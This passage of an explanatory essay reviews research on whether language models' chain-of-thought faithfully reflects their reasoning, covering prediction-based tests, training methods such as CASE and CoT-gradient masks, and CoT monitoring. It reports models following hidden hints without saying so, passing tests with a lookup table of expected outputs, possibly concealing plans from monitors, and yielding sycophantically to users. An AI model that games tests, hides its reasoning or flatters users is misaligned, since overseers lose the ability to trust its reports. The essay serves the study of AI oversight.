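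Someone deciding whether to deploy a model is more interested in what it will do next. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. The observer sees the model's answer to one question, with or without its explanation, and predicts the model's answer to a slightly different question. The explanation is faithful to the extent that it improves these predictions.

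*Position* (2026) describes a more direct version, in which the researcher changes the factors presented as decisive in the reasoning. For example, if a model writes that it refused a loan because of the applicant's low income, the researcher can raise the income and see whether the decision changes.

By this standard, reasoning can be faithful without affecting the answer. A remark such as "I am going along with the professor here" would help an observer predict that the answer would change if the hint were removed, even if the model would have given the same answer without writing the remark. But the lines about 340 and 68 might be both necessary and sufficient for 408 and still do little to help an observer predict whether the model will get 170 × 240 right.

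Defining faithfulness by prediction has the drawback that the result depends on which related inputs the researcher chooses. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that explanations helped both people and judge models, but how much they helped varied with how the changed questions were made.

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained a model by rewarding reasoning that let another model predict the first model's answer to a changed question, such as the same question without a hint. The first model could still follow hints, but it had to acknowledge in its reasoning when a hint had changed its answer and avoid claiming this when the hint had not.

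With OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, training raised the predictor's score on hinted questions by 35 points, on a measure that penalises both missed and false admissions. On a more general mix of related questions, accuracy rose by only 2 points. The gains did not carry over to hints that argued against an answer. So the training seems to have taught the model to report a certain kind of influence. When a chain was unhelpful, the method had the model rewrite it to state the hint's influence explicitly. Such a statement can be true even if it played no part in producing the answer.

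Monitoring a model for bad behaviour requires even less, because the reasoning only has to be sufficient for the monitor's verdict, not for the model's answer. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR asks whether the reasoning contains enough information for developers to monitor the model, not whether it contains everything relevant. If a coding model writes "the tests only check eight inputs, so I'll return those eight outputs", that is enough to raise an alarm, though not enough to reproduce its program.

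Necessity matters more here than for the other purposes, because it limits what a model can do without leaving a trace. A commenter on *AI CoT reasoning is often unfaithful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that following an easy hint takes so little reasoning that a model can do it in a single pass. A model's failure to mention a hint is therefore weak evidence that it could hide a plan requiring many steps. The commenter hopes that written reasoning will reveal schemes too complicated for the model to carry out without writing them down. This argument doesn't cover simple misconduct, such as an easy way of cheating on a test.

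### Training a model to need its reasoning

If reasoning is more revealing when a model needs it, developers could try to make models need it more. Jia and colleagues tried four methods. All use a standard form of reinforcement learning with unchanged rewards, and differ only in how the model's weights are updated:

- *Update mask:* during each update, the answer's tokens can't draw on the prompt's tokens.
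- *Gradient mask:* they can, but the update doesn't strengthen that link.
- *CoT gradient:* only the tokens of the written reasoning contribute directly to the update.
- *FACT:* a deliberate disturbance to the internal representation of the prompt teaches the model to depend on it less.

They compared these with ordinary training on tasks that offered a shortcut. In the arithmetic task, the prompt contained a professor's guess, which was right 75% of the time. In the code task, a model could pass the visible tests by storing their expected outputs in a lookup table instead of repairing the program. In the third task, the models trained on ordinary mathematics problems and saw misleading hints only afterwards.

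| Task | Did the methods prevent the shortcut? | Did the shortcut appear in the reasoning? |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic with a professor's guess (Gemma 3 1B) | Partly, with CoT gradient | Much more often with all four methods than with ordinary training |
| Code repair (Gemma 3 4B) | No. All versions passed nearly all visible tests and about 32% of hidden ones | Almost never with ordinary training or gradient mask, much more often with the other three |
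| Mathematics with hints added later (Qwen2.5-7B) | No. CoT gradient and ordinary training followed wrong hints about equally | Implicitly in about 90% of cases with CoT gradient, and less and less with ordinary training |

The improvement on the mathematics task is the most encouraging, because the model's training included no hints. The model also kept its accuracy on problems without hints.

In the arithmetic task, the written hint affected the answer. Jia and colleagues altered the guess in either the prompt or the reasoning and compared how much the answer changed. After ordinary training, the answer depended mainly on the guess in the prompt. After training with CoT gradient or either mask, it depended about equally on both guesses or more on the one in the reasoning.

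It is less clear whether the reasoning became more truthful. In the arithmetic task, a chain counted as mentioning the hint if it contained the hint's value. A model that follows the hint and states its answer before the end of its reasoning will pass this test even if the reasoning doesn't attribute the number to the hint. In the mathematics task, the rate of explicit acknowledgement held steady with CoT gradient, while the implicit rate rose.

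The code task raises a similar doubt. In the example that Jia and colleagues print, the reasoning contains a complaint about unhandled inputs, the phrase "a corrected version", and then the lookup table. A monitor can see the trick, even though it is described as a repair. The final program contains the same table, so a monitor that read only the program would find it too. The training has led the model to draft its answer in the reasoning. This will also make the reasoning look more sufficient, because an outside model can read the answer from the draft.

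Wang and colleagues provide a cleaner test of whether such methods change the reasoning or just remove the alternative to it. Their method, CASE, has two parts. One is training on altered examples, such as reasoning that leads to a different answer or questions with a misleading hint. The other is the mask described earlier, which hides the question from the answer's tokens when the model is in use. They tried each part alone on Llama-3.1-8B, using the easier school science questions of ARC:

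| Version | Accuracy | Answers changed when dots replaced the reasoning | Overall faithfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 92.2% | 4.2% | 0.165 |
| Training only | 94.6% | 7.8% | 0.217 |
| Mask only | 93.4% | 61.0% | 0.627 |
| Both | 94.4% | 63.6% | 0.646 |

Nearly all of the gain comes from the mask, which operates only while the model writes its answer and leaves the weights alone. The reasoning is therefore the kind of text that the unmodified model already wrote, and if that text was misleading before, it still is. The reasoning also seems to have been enough to produce the right answer all along, since accuracy did not fall when the mask hid the question. The mask removed the model's backup, which was to answer from the question directly. With dots for reasoning and the question hidden, the model has little besides the answer options, and guessing among four options would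 change about 75% of its answers. The probability of necessity rose from about 0.04 to 0.61 without any improvement in what the model wrote.

A good reply is that faithfulness is a relation between a text and a process, and one way to make them agree is to change the process. If the model now has to use the reasoning to reach its answer, we have more reason to treat the reasoning as an explanation of that answer than we did when the model could ignore it. A reader who finds a mistake in the steps also has more reason to expect it to affect the answer.

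The reply covers only the step from the reasoning to the answer. It doesn't address how the question shaped the reasoning, so a hint that leads a model to write "17 × 4 = 58" would still go unmentioned. The answer can also still draw on unwritten information from the question, carried in the model's internal representation of the reasoning. Deleting the question before the model answers would prevent this, but Wang and colleagues found that deletion gave lower accuracy and lower faithfulness scores than the mask.

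Greater dependence on written text may also make a model easier to mislead. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty report that the models with the highest step scores were more sycophantic, meaning they gave in more readily to a user's wrong suggestion. Across 11 models, the product of a model's step score and its resistance to such suggestions had a correlation of 0.66 with how well it spotted planted errors. Some of those step scores are doubtful, as the figures for o4-mini showed, but the pattern makes sense because a model that can't fall back on its own knowledge has less basis for rejecting a bad argument, whether the argument comes from its own reasoning or from the user.
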